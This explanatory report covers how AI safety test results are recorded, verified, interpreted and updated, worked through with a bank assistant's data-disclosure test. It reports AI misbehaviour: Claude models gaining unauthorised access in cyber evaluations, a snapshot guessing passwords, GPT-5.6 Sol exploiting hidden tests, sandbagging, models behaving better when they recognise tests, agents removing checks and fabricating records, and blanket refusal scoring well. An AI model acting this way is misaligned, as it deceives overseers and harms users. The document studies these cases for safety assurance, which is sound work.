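| Claim | The assistant discloses another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations | The same result may be irrelevant to a different claim |
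| Model | The provider's version dated 20 August 2026, with its answers to 50 fixed questions on the day of the run | The version name alone would not reveal a silent replacement |
| System | Release 31 of the assistant, including its output filter | The software around the model affects what customers see |
| Prompts and tools | Full text of instructions version 31; a read-only payment lookup limited to the customer's own accounts | Both determine what the assistant can disclose |
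| Test set | Disclosure set 7, with 300,000 scripted customers, 40% of them hostile; unpublished | Set 8 may be harder |
| Grader | A dated grading model with rubric version 5; it caught 98 of 100 planted disclosures on 10 September | A different grader might have counted differently |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (randomness) 0.7, as in live use; replies of up to 800 tokens | A less random setting may hide rare replies |
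| Number of runs | One per scripted customer, on 12 and 13 September 2026 | Repeated attempts give rare failures more chances to appear |
| Exclusions | 212 conversations cut off by server errors, under a rule written beforehand | Dropping awkward cases can turn a fail into a pass |
| Result | No disclosures in 299,788 conversations; 95% upper limit of 0.9993 in 100,000 | This is the figure to compare with the ceiling |
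| Raw outputs | All 300,000 transcripts, in protected storage | Someone can regrade them or look for other failures |
| Who ran it | Priya Nair, testing team; checked by Tom Weld, risk team | There is someone to ask |
| Lapses | On 14 December 2026, or sooner if the model or tools change, access to records widens, or the bank edits the instructions about identity, accounts or other people | The result doesn't stay valid by default |

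The number of excluded conversations can determine whether the test meets its target. With no disclosures, the upper limit on the disclosure rate stays below 1 in 100,000 only if at least 299,572 conversations count, so server errors could cut off at most 428 of the 300,000. If they had cut off 500, the test would have fallen short, though the headline result would still have been "no disclosures".

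Software should fill in most of these fields during the run, because people make mistakes when they write them up afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a change to one test's grading that was not yet in use in the runs behind the published scores. In February it had replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified", the exact name of the test set, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. These errors are small, but a reader who tried to reproduce the scores would have used the wrong grading method or the wrong tasks.

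Even a precise record can require readers to trust the developer. Anthropic discloses that it tested Opus 5's AI research ability on an earlier snapshot, a version of the model saved before training ended. It considers the snapshot representative of the final version. That may well be right, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the note how it checked.

### Deciding whether a result survives a new system prompt

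Suppose the bank's team wants to replace version 31 of the instructions (the system prompt) with version 32 in October. A risk officer who took no part in the test has to decide whether September's result would still hold. She first confirms that the model's version, its answers to the fixed questions, the tools and the filter all match the record. Then she compares the two sets of instructions line by line and finds two edits. One corrects a branch's opening hours. The other tells the assistant to name the other person involved in a payment, so that it writes "you paid Ms Khan £40" instead of "you made a payment of £40".

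The result would still hold after the edit to the opening hours, because they have nothing to do with disclosure. The second edit concerns other people, which the record lists as a reason for the result to lapse. The bank also has to revise the rubric before a new run, because Ms Khan's name may count as a disclosure under version 5.

A quick test of 3,000 conversations would take 1% of the effort of the full run, and a confirmed disclosure would be a good reason to reject version 32. But 3,000 clean conversations would not be enough to approve it, because they would only put the upper limit on the disclosure rate at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the bank's ceiling. Unless she can argue from the wording that an edit cannot affect disclosure, the bank has to run the full set again. She has no such argument for the payment edit, so the bank keeps the assistant on version 31 until the new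 run is complete.

If the record had contained only "tested in September, passed", she would have had to either repeat the full test for the edit to the opening hours as well or approve both edits without testing them.

### Logs, system cards and risk reports

Few people outside the bank would need that much detail about one test. Developers write different documents about the same models for different kinds of reader.

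Technical logs record individual events or whole transcripts, and engineers and investigators can use them to answer questions that nobody had when the software wrote them. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored transcripts of cyber evaluations and identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

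Model cards, also called system cards, are written for customers, researchers and journalists. Anthropic publishes one with each model release. It describes the model's capabilities and safeguards, and how the model affects the company's latest overall risk assessment. The Opus 5 card is more than 190 pages long, and most of it covers tests run before the release.

A periodic risk report assesses all of a developer's models and protections together, so readers can judge whether the company as a whole is keeping the danger acceptably low. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims and lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The numbering changed between editions,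 so readers cannot use it to follow an argument from one to the next. Claim 2 was the alignment assessment in the February *Risk Report* (2026). In August, Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and the alignment assessment supports part of Claim 3.

The reports do seem to contain real disclosures. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical at first but found that the August edition revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to publish. That view depends on the company not having silently left out the worst.

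### How "very low" became "low"

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk for Opus 5 (the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's misaligned actions) "very low". On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated it "low", so at first sight the newer model looks more dangerous.

The July rating rested largely on a comparison with Fable 5, which already had a "very low" rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and seemed no worse aligned. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic had caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An intermediate snapshot that was accidentally logged out of a service had tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that occasional acts of this kind, in pursuit of a user's task, posed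 no significant risk of catastrophe.

Opus 5.5 then achieved the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, an automated audit that puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and outside evaluators including METR had tested the model before release. The scores, the additions and the outside testing do not explain a worse rating.

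In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic says it now assesses the risk as "low rather than very low" because recent disclosures of incidents in cyber evaluations had increased its uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had reported the same reason when the August risk report came out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also published between the two cards, describes the incidents. Three of them, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, happened because a misconfigured test environment gave models internet access. On 4 August, UK AISI reported a fourth incident, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. In all four cases, the models were running without cyber safeguards for the sake of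 the test.

The rating changed because of incidents that became public within two weeks of the Opus 5 card. Opus 5's own rating was based on a comparison with earlier models, so the new doubt applies to it too, and the two ratings don't show that Opus 5.5 is the riskier model.

A reader can trace the change, but not from the two Opus cards alone. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card says the risk "remains" low and refers to the August report, so a reader coming from the Opus 5 card would see no sign that the rating had changed. An earlier error makes the change harder to trace. Until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June, the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card gave the risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anyone who had saved the uncorrected summary would have seen "low" in both June and September. Readers also can't tell how far the rating moved, because Anthropic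 attaches no probability to either term where it states the ratings.

Capability scores need similar care. Anthropic recalculates its index of overall capability for every model whenever it adds a new one, so the same model can have slightly different scores in two cards.

Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified safety cases where overseers could trace changes between versions. An easier improvement would be to add one line to each card giving the previous rating, the new rating and the reason for any difference.

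### What the law requires

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier versions, how developers built and tested it, and the changes they make during its lifetime. The provider must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The bank's record would supply much of the test documentation.

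Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications. The Act lists minimum log entries for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, but for other high-risk systems it states only the general purposes logs must serve. Under related articles, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but usually need to keep logs for only six months. Anthropic's fourth incident came to light about seven months after it happened. The six-month rule doesn't apply to those test transcripts, but a fault in a live system could stay hidden just as long.

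General-purpose models fall under different rules. Developers of the most capable ones can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to sending the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If they deliberately change a model already on the market, they must finish any required update to the report before releasing the changed model. Each new version of the report needs a date, a version number and a log of what changed and why. The Opus 5.5 summary lacks this kind of entry, but the code requires it only in the full reports, which go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

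California's SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The public has no right to see these summaries. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details in the documents the law makes them publish, but they must describe what they removed as far as they safely can and keep the original text for five years.

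OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both SB 53 and the EU code. For internal use, it covers only the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

### Protecting logs against alteration

An employee who wants a test to pass, an intruder, or an AI agent with access to the files may quietly rewrite a log. The Indian Express reports that on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage. Such storage accepts new files but blocks changes to existing ones, including deletion, usually until a set date. This makes investigations more reliable and prevents accidental edits.

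Another method, a hash chain, lets people detect changes. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different one. Each new fingerprint also depends on the one before:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the new log entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means the two are joined, and H is the hash function. If someone later changes "1 disclosure" to "0 disclosures" in entry 40, fingerprint 40 no longer matches, nor do any of the later ones. An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. A rewritten chain won't match the copies held elsewhere.

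Neither method helps if an entry is false or missing from the start, so the logging software has to run where neither the agent nor the testing team can alter it. Numbering the conversations in order makes gaps visible. Permanent storage can conflict with customers' right to have their data deleted. The bank could encrypt each customer's conversations with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to delete them. The unreadable file and its fingerprint would remain, so the chain would stay intact, though a regulator might not always accept this as deletion.

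### Whether paperwork replaces safety

The complaint about tick-box safety cases also applies to records, because keeping a record doesn't make the assistant any safer. The bank could complete every row even if none of its 300,000 scripted customers asked the one question that makes the assistant reveal a stranger's payments.

But a record does let other people prove a claim wrong. Nobody can refute a claim as vague as "we tested the assistant thoroughly". The bank's record gives an upper limit of 0.9993 in 100,000 and shows that the grader caught 98 of 100 planted disclosures. From the record, anyone can calculate that if the grader really misses 2% of disclosures, the limit rises to about 1.02 in 100,000, just above the ceiling, and the bank needed about 5,900 more clean conversations. Similarly, Anthropic's stored transcripts showed that its first count of three incidents was too low.

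This defence works only if somebody reads the records and has a reason to find mistakes. Once a quarter, the bank could pick a record at random and ask a colleague who didn't work on the test to repeat part of it using only the record. If they can't, the bank should treat the result as lapsed.

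## Why a tool's output is not yet evidence for a safety claim

Suppose a colleague at the bank repeats September's disclosure test from its record and, like the first team, finds no disclosures. The result is now well established, but it concerns scripted customers and the bank's claim concerns real ones. To get from "the test found no disclosures" to "the assistant is acceptably safe for our customers", the bank has to assume that:

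1. the grader counts the disclosures that would harm a customer
2. the testers tried hard enough to make the assistant disclose data
3. the scripted conversations resemble real ones
4. the assistant behaves the same way when it recognises a test
5. the test contains enough conversations for a rate as low as 1 in 100,000
6. the bank's other checks do not share the test's blind spots

If the bank is 90% sure of each assumption and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 53% sure that all six hold. The 95% confidence that statisticians attach to an upper limit accounts only for the size of the sample, not for the other items on the list.

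Developers often leave this reasoning out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report their tests of dangerous capabilities, they usually don't explain why the results, which often seem to show strong capability, indicate that a model is safe.

### Whether the score measures the property named

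A test has construct validity if its score reflects the property people use it to measure. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests three questions for choosing what to measure: what the overall safety concern is, which outcomes belong to it, and which factors are measurable. If the concern is that a non-expert could make a bioweapon, one relevant outcome is that a model provides technically sound protocols for making dangerous agents. Each concern involves several outcomes and each outcome allows several measures, so two careful teams can start from the same concern and report different numbers.

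The bank is worried about privacy, specifically that a stranger could learn about a customer's money. Its grader might look for names and account numbers in the assistant's replies. It would then miss a reply like "your neighbour is overdrawn too", which reveals a customer's finances without including a name or account number.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) likewise cautions that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the paper's case against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and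 how often it rejects harmless ones. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a $5 million grant programme, also counts both as failures and asks researchers to state precisely what passes and why it matters.

The same problem could arise at the bank. An assistant that refused to discuss any payment would pass the disclosure test, and the claim about disclosures would be true. But a customer trying to stop a fraudulent payment would get no help, so the assistant would not be acceptably safe in this use.

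A score can also have a name that is broader than what it measures. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, launched a "Safety Index". Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the index with incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but the index measures only how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common attacks. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step, and it may be useful to a company choosing a chatbot. But an agent could get the highest score and still delete a customer's files while carrying out a harmless request.

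Small choices in scoring can also change what a test measures. According to Anthropic's paper, results may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the answers. In an example from Business Standard, a grading model may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if the reply also contains harmful information.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

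METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On the software METR used, Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

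METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes equates finding a hidden answer with being able to write the program. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

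METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. Using other evidence is reasonable when a measurement fails. However, OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and they could also be unreliable if Sol cheated on those tests as it did on METR's.

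### Whether the testers drew out what the model can do

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators may improve the model's instructions, give it better tools, let it try many times or train it further on similar tasks. Poor elicitation most weakens claims that a model can't do something, because a model that fails with a weak set-up may succeed with a better one.

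Suppose an attack on the bank's assistant works in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries it 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one. The tester's report of no successes would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence of what a patient attacker can achieve.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. The LessWrong essay argues that the companies' own tests fail to bring out their models' full capabilities.

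A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic takes this possibility seriously in its risk report. People could instruct a model to do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.

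Simple forms of sandbagging can leave a statistical trace. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for it with a method that many school examinations use. In a common version, the chance that a model passes a test item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's level on the trait, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates models above that level from models below it. If *a* and θ are both 1, the model should pass an easy item (*b* = −2) 95% of the time and a hard one (*b* = 2) 27% of the time. A model that passed easy and hard items equally often would look suspicious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the method can detect naive sandbagging. A model that deliberately failed the hard items first would be more difficult to catch.

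### Whether the tests resemble use

Even a thorough search may take place in the wrong setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

The length of the conversation is one common difference. Many safety tests send a single prompt and grade a single reply. According to Anthropic's November paper, people extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Business Standard describes one example, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. In Anthropic's method, a second model plays the user and reacts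 to the replies, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, tested 15 proprietary models with two kinds of attack. Attacks in a single message succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. More importantly here, the two tests ranked the models differently, so the bank couldn't estimate a model's risk in longer conversations by multiplying its single-message score by a standard factor.

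A hostile customer at the bank might first ask about his own payments to his brother, then whether they arrived, and then what else reached his brother's account that day. Scripts that end after one question would not test the later questions.

Starting from real use can make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains how the company takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates tool responses using recorded tool calls and a snapshot of the files. If the simulated responses are inconsistent, the agent may notice that the setting is artificial.

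### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse as a result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, reported that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. It also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed they were being tested. A developer who sees covert behaviour fall during training therefore has to ask how much of the fall is due to test recognition.

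*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did better in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test was about respecting warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

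The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain more of their performance than merely recognizing that they are being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agent was told. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose and telling it the wrong one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions. The real cases matched the test cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

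A smaller experiment seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the two results may not conflict.

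Models' ability to recognise tests also makes improvement hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch tendencies that were more worrying. But METR could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. It doesn't think a traditional evaluation before deployment can settle whether they have, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

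The bank's one advantage is that its live monitoring covers real customer conversations. If the assistant discloses nothing in 300,000 tests and then discloses data to five customers in a month, the tests have missed something, whether or not recognition is the cause.

### How many clean results a rate needs

Let *p* be the chance of a disclosure in one conversation. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no disclosure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

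*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, the bank needs about 300,000 tests with no disclosures to support its claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000. After only 3,000 such tests, the assistant could still be making 1,000 disclosures a month.

Monitoring adds another factor. If a monitor has recall *r*, the chance that a conversation contains a disclosure and the monitor catches it is *p* × *r*. A clean period limits that product to 3/*n*, so the limit on the disclosure rate itself is

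*p* ≈ 3/(*nr*)

If a monitor with 80% recall finds no failures in a month of one million conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 267,000. This is stronger evidence than the launch test, as long as the assistant stayed the same throughout the month and the conversations were independent.

| Clean conversations | Recall | 95% upper limit | Disclosures a month at that rate |
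|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tests | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 tests | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 tests | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 live | 80% | 1 in 267,000 | About 4 |
| 1,000,000 live | 10% | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |

A month with three confirmed disclosures can still meet the ceiling of 1 in 100,000. About 7.75 replaces the 3 in the formula, and at 80% recall the limit is just under the ceiling. With four disclosures, the limit is above it.

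The last row shows that a scanner with an average recall of 80% can still miss most mentions of a particular kind. If it catches only one in ten indirect mentions of another customer, there could be 30 of them in a month, three times the ceiling, and the scanner could still flag none.

The conversations must also be independent. Suppose the bank's testers wrote 3,000 scripts and had software produce 100 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If those changes never affect whether the assistant discloses data, the bank has really run 3,000 tests, and the limit returns to 1 in 1,000. Between the extremes, the effective number of tests is roughly

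*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of versions per script and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 conversations are worth about 27,500, and the limit is about 1 in 9,000.

The mix of conversations also affects the limit. In the bank's September test, 40% of the scripted customers were hostile, so 180,000 were ordinary. Suppose that only 1% are hostile in live use, and that the assistant's only fault is that it sometimes confuses two ordinary customers with the same name. The hostile tests can't reveal that fault, so the limit for live use is about 1 in 60,000, or 17 disclosures a month. The bank would need nearly 120,000 more ordinary conversations to support its claim.

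Test recognition can reduce the sample in the same way. If the assistant recognises 80% of the tests and never discloses data in those, only the remaining 60,000 conversations are informative, and the limit is 1 in 20,000. The bank can't calculate this correction exactly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Whether several results share one flaw

The bank can reduce these doubts by combining several results, but only to the extent that the results could be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a test and a live scanner each miss 10% of the ways the assistant can disclose data. Together they miss about 1% if their errors are unrelated, but may miss the full 10% if both rely on the same grading model and rubric.

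Public benchmarks overlap more than their names suggest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Good scores on all eight are therefore closer to three pieces of evidence than eight. Because of this overlap, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. The bank could run such a test every day to look for changes in the model, but ten items are far too few to detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

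OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations from training and use, and AI agents that search for failures. These approaches have partly different weaknesses. An agent may recognise both a fixed test and a simulation based on a real conversation, so good results from both could share that flaw. Monitoring live work avoids the artificial setting but depends on what the monitors can detect. OpenAI notes that its internal monitoring reflects the work of its own researchers, so the findings may not apply to other settings.

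The bank can look for checks that work by different means. Software that compares account numbers doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, and a customer's complaint doesn't depend on the bank's rubric. A human red team may think of an attack that the scripts don't include. Each check misses a lot on its own, but for different reasons.

### Why clean tests cannot rule out catastrophe

For the worst harms, the required sample is too large to collect. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as a failure rate below one in a billion per hour for the software that keeps an aircraft flying. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

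Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem through probabilities of future success. If people start with no useful knowledge about a system's reliability and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is about

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another billion is about one in a million. Someone who expects it to last that long after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost as confident before the test, for other reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such reasons, including good development methods, experience with similar systems and backup programs written by separate teams, and concluded that none could justify that much confidence. Separate teams, for instance, tend to make mistakes on the same difficult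 inputs.

A popular AI service can accumulate billions of conversations quickly, but this doesn't solve the problem, because greater volume also gives a rare failure more chances to occur. After any clean period, the rule of three limits the expected number of failures in the next period of equal use to about three, whether that period contains a thousand conversations or a trillion. The bank can tolerate three disclosures next month, but nobody could accept a limit of three catastrophes.

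The evidence also arrives too late. A developer can't release a model to find out how often it causes mass deaths, and simulations of such events raise the same doubts about realism and whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. By the time a model had a long record of use without incident, its developer would probably have replaced it.

### What weaker evidence can still support

Few decisions require proof of a one-in-a-billion rate, and evidence too weak for a broad claim may be enough for a narrower one. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the test underestimated all six models, which did better in real use. But OpenAI says that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The same test could therefore help a developer choose between two models, even though it couldn't accurately measure how often either would ignore a warning.

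Lee and colleagues describe arguments by comparison, in which a developer tries to show that a system is no worse than what it would replace. The bank could compare its assistant with its call centre, provided it counts disclosures the same way for both. The baseline is often the weak point, because many existing systems never had a formal safety assessment either.

It is also easier to show that a model fails than to show that it never does. OpenAI's searching agents, which can modify tasks and adapt their next attempts to a model's response, found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. One confirmed case disproves the claim that a model never does such things, though the testers still need to check that the situation could occur in real use.

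The bank could also argue that the system cannot cause the harm. Suppose the assistant can look up payments only through a database that checks the customer's login and returns nothing from other accounts. The bank can then inspect the permission rules and test them with ordinary software methods, without predicting everything the language model might say. This argument is much stronger than one based on any number of refusals by the model. But it covers only information that passes through the database, so the bank needs a separate argument for the assistant's notes on past conversations.

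Safeguards can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the bank switches off its output filter and finds no disclosure in 30,000 tests, so the assistant discloses data in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. The bank then gives the filter 60 planted disclosures, and the filter blocks them all, so it misses at most 1 in 20. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 200,000. Showing that limit directly would take 600,000 conversations without a disclosure. However, both limits hold together with about 90% confidence instead of 95%. The bank must also assume that the filter blocks the assistant's real disclosures as reliably as the planted ones. The multiplication is wrong if the assistant mostly leaks data in indirect remarks that the filter misses.

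Developers use similar arguments for catastrophic risks. In its August risk report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also makes claims about safeguards, with varying confidence. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour only "somewhat likely" to be. To argue that such misalignment is absent, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and its alignment tests.

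If models recognise the alignment tests, the other three arguments may still hold, which is a good reason to make them, but none of them provides a measured failure rate. The claim about covert capabilities also depends on good elicitation, because a model that is good at deceiving might deliberately fail the tests for that ability.

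## Updating a safety case when evidence or the system changes

The bank controls the permission rules on its database, but the provider controls the model that writes the replies. If the provider replaces that model, somebody at the bank has to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. A dynamic safety case makes this easier by linking each claim to its evidence and to measurements from live use, so that the bank can trace a change or a bad reading to the part of the argument now in doubt.

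Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes them as a general framework whose stages include identifying sources of uncertainty, analysing operational data and updating confidence in the affected claims. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) applies the framework to the most capable general-purpose models, using a template argument about offensive cyber capabilities as an example.

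Cârlan and colleagues borrowed safety performance indicators (SPIs) from self-driving cars, where the standard UL 4600 introduced them. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a breach counts against one specific claim in the safety case. The average length of a conversation isn't an SPI because no safety claim depends on it. Some SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as confirmed disclosures, while others give earlier warning, such as the number of replies the filter blocks.

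| Claim in the bank's safety case | Evidence | Indicator and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The database returns only the logged-in customer's records | Tests of the permission rules | No record opened outside the customer's own accounts |
| The assistant discloses another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations | 300,000 simulated conversations | Fewer than three confirmed disclosures a week |
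| The scanner catches most disclosures | Planted disclosures | At least 75% of this month's planted examples caught |
| The simulated conversations resemble real ones | A comparison of topics | A population stability index below 0.2 |

If customers' topics shift and the index reaches 0.3, the simulated conversations support the claim about the disclosure rate less well, even though nobody has seen a disclosure and the bank has no new reason to doubt its database. A fall in the scanner's catch rate affects more claims, because a week with one confirmed disclosure may have contained several that the scanner missed. The bank therefore has to record how its claims depend on each other as well as which indicator belongs to which claim.

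### Replacing the model behind the assistant

Suppose the provider gives 30 days' notice that it will retire the model the bank uses, and offers both the old and new models until then. The bank can classify its evidence as valid, invalid or uncertain, following the framework in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025).

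| Evidence | After the swap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the database's permission rules | Valid | The rules bind any model, provided the bank leaves the lookup tool and its access rights alone |
| Simulated conversations and replays of saved attacks | Invalid | They show how the old model replied, though the bank can reuse the scripts and attacks |
| Months of live monitoring | Invalid as a measure of the new model | The old rate remains useful as a baseline |
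| Catch rates of the filter and scanner | Uncertain | The new model may word a disclosure differently |
| The comparison of topics | Valid at first | Customers arrive with the same questions, but may hold longer conversations with a better assistant |
| The judgment that ten disclosures a month are too many | Valid | The harm to a customer doesn't depend on the model |

Each piece of evidence judged still valid needs its own argument for why it is. For example, if the bank also upgrades the lookup tool to suit the new model, the earlier permission tests no longer apply. The bank would do better to make the two changes a few weeks apart.

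A new model may well be better than the old one at most things, but that is not enough reason to keep the other evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of deception.

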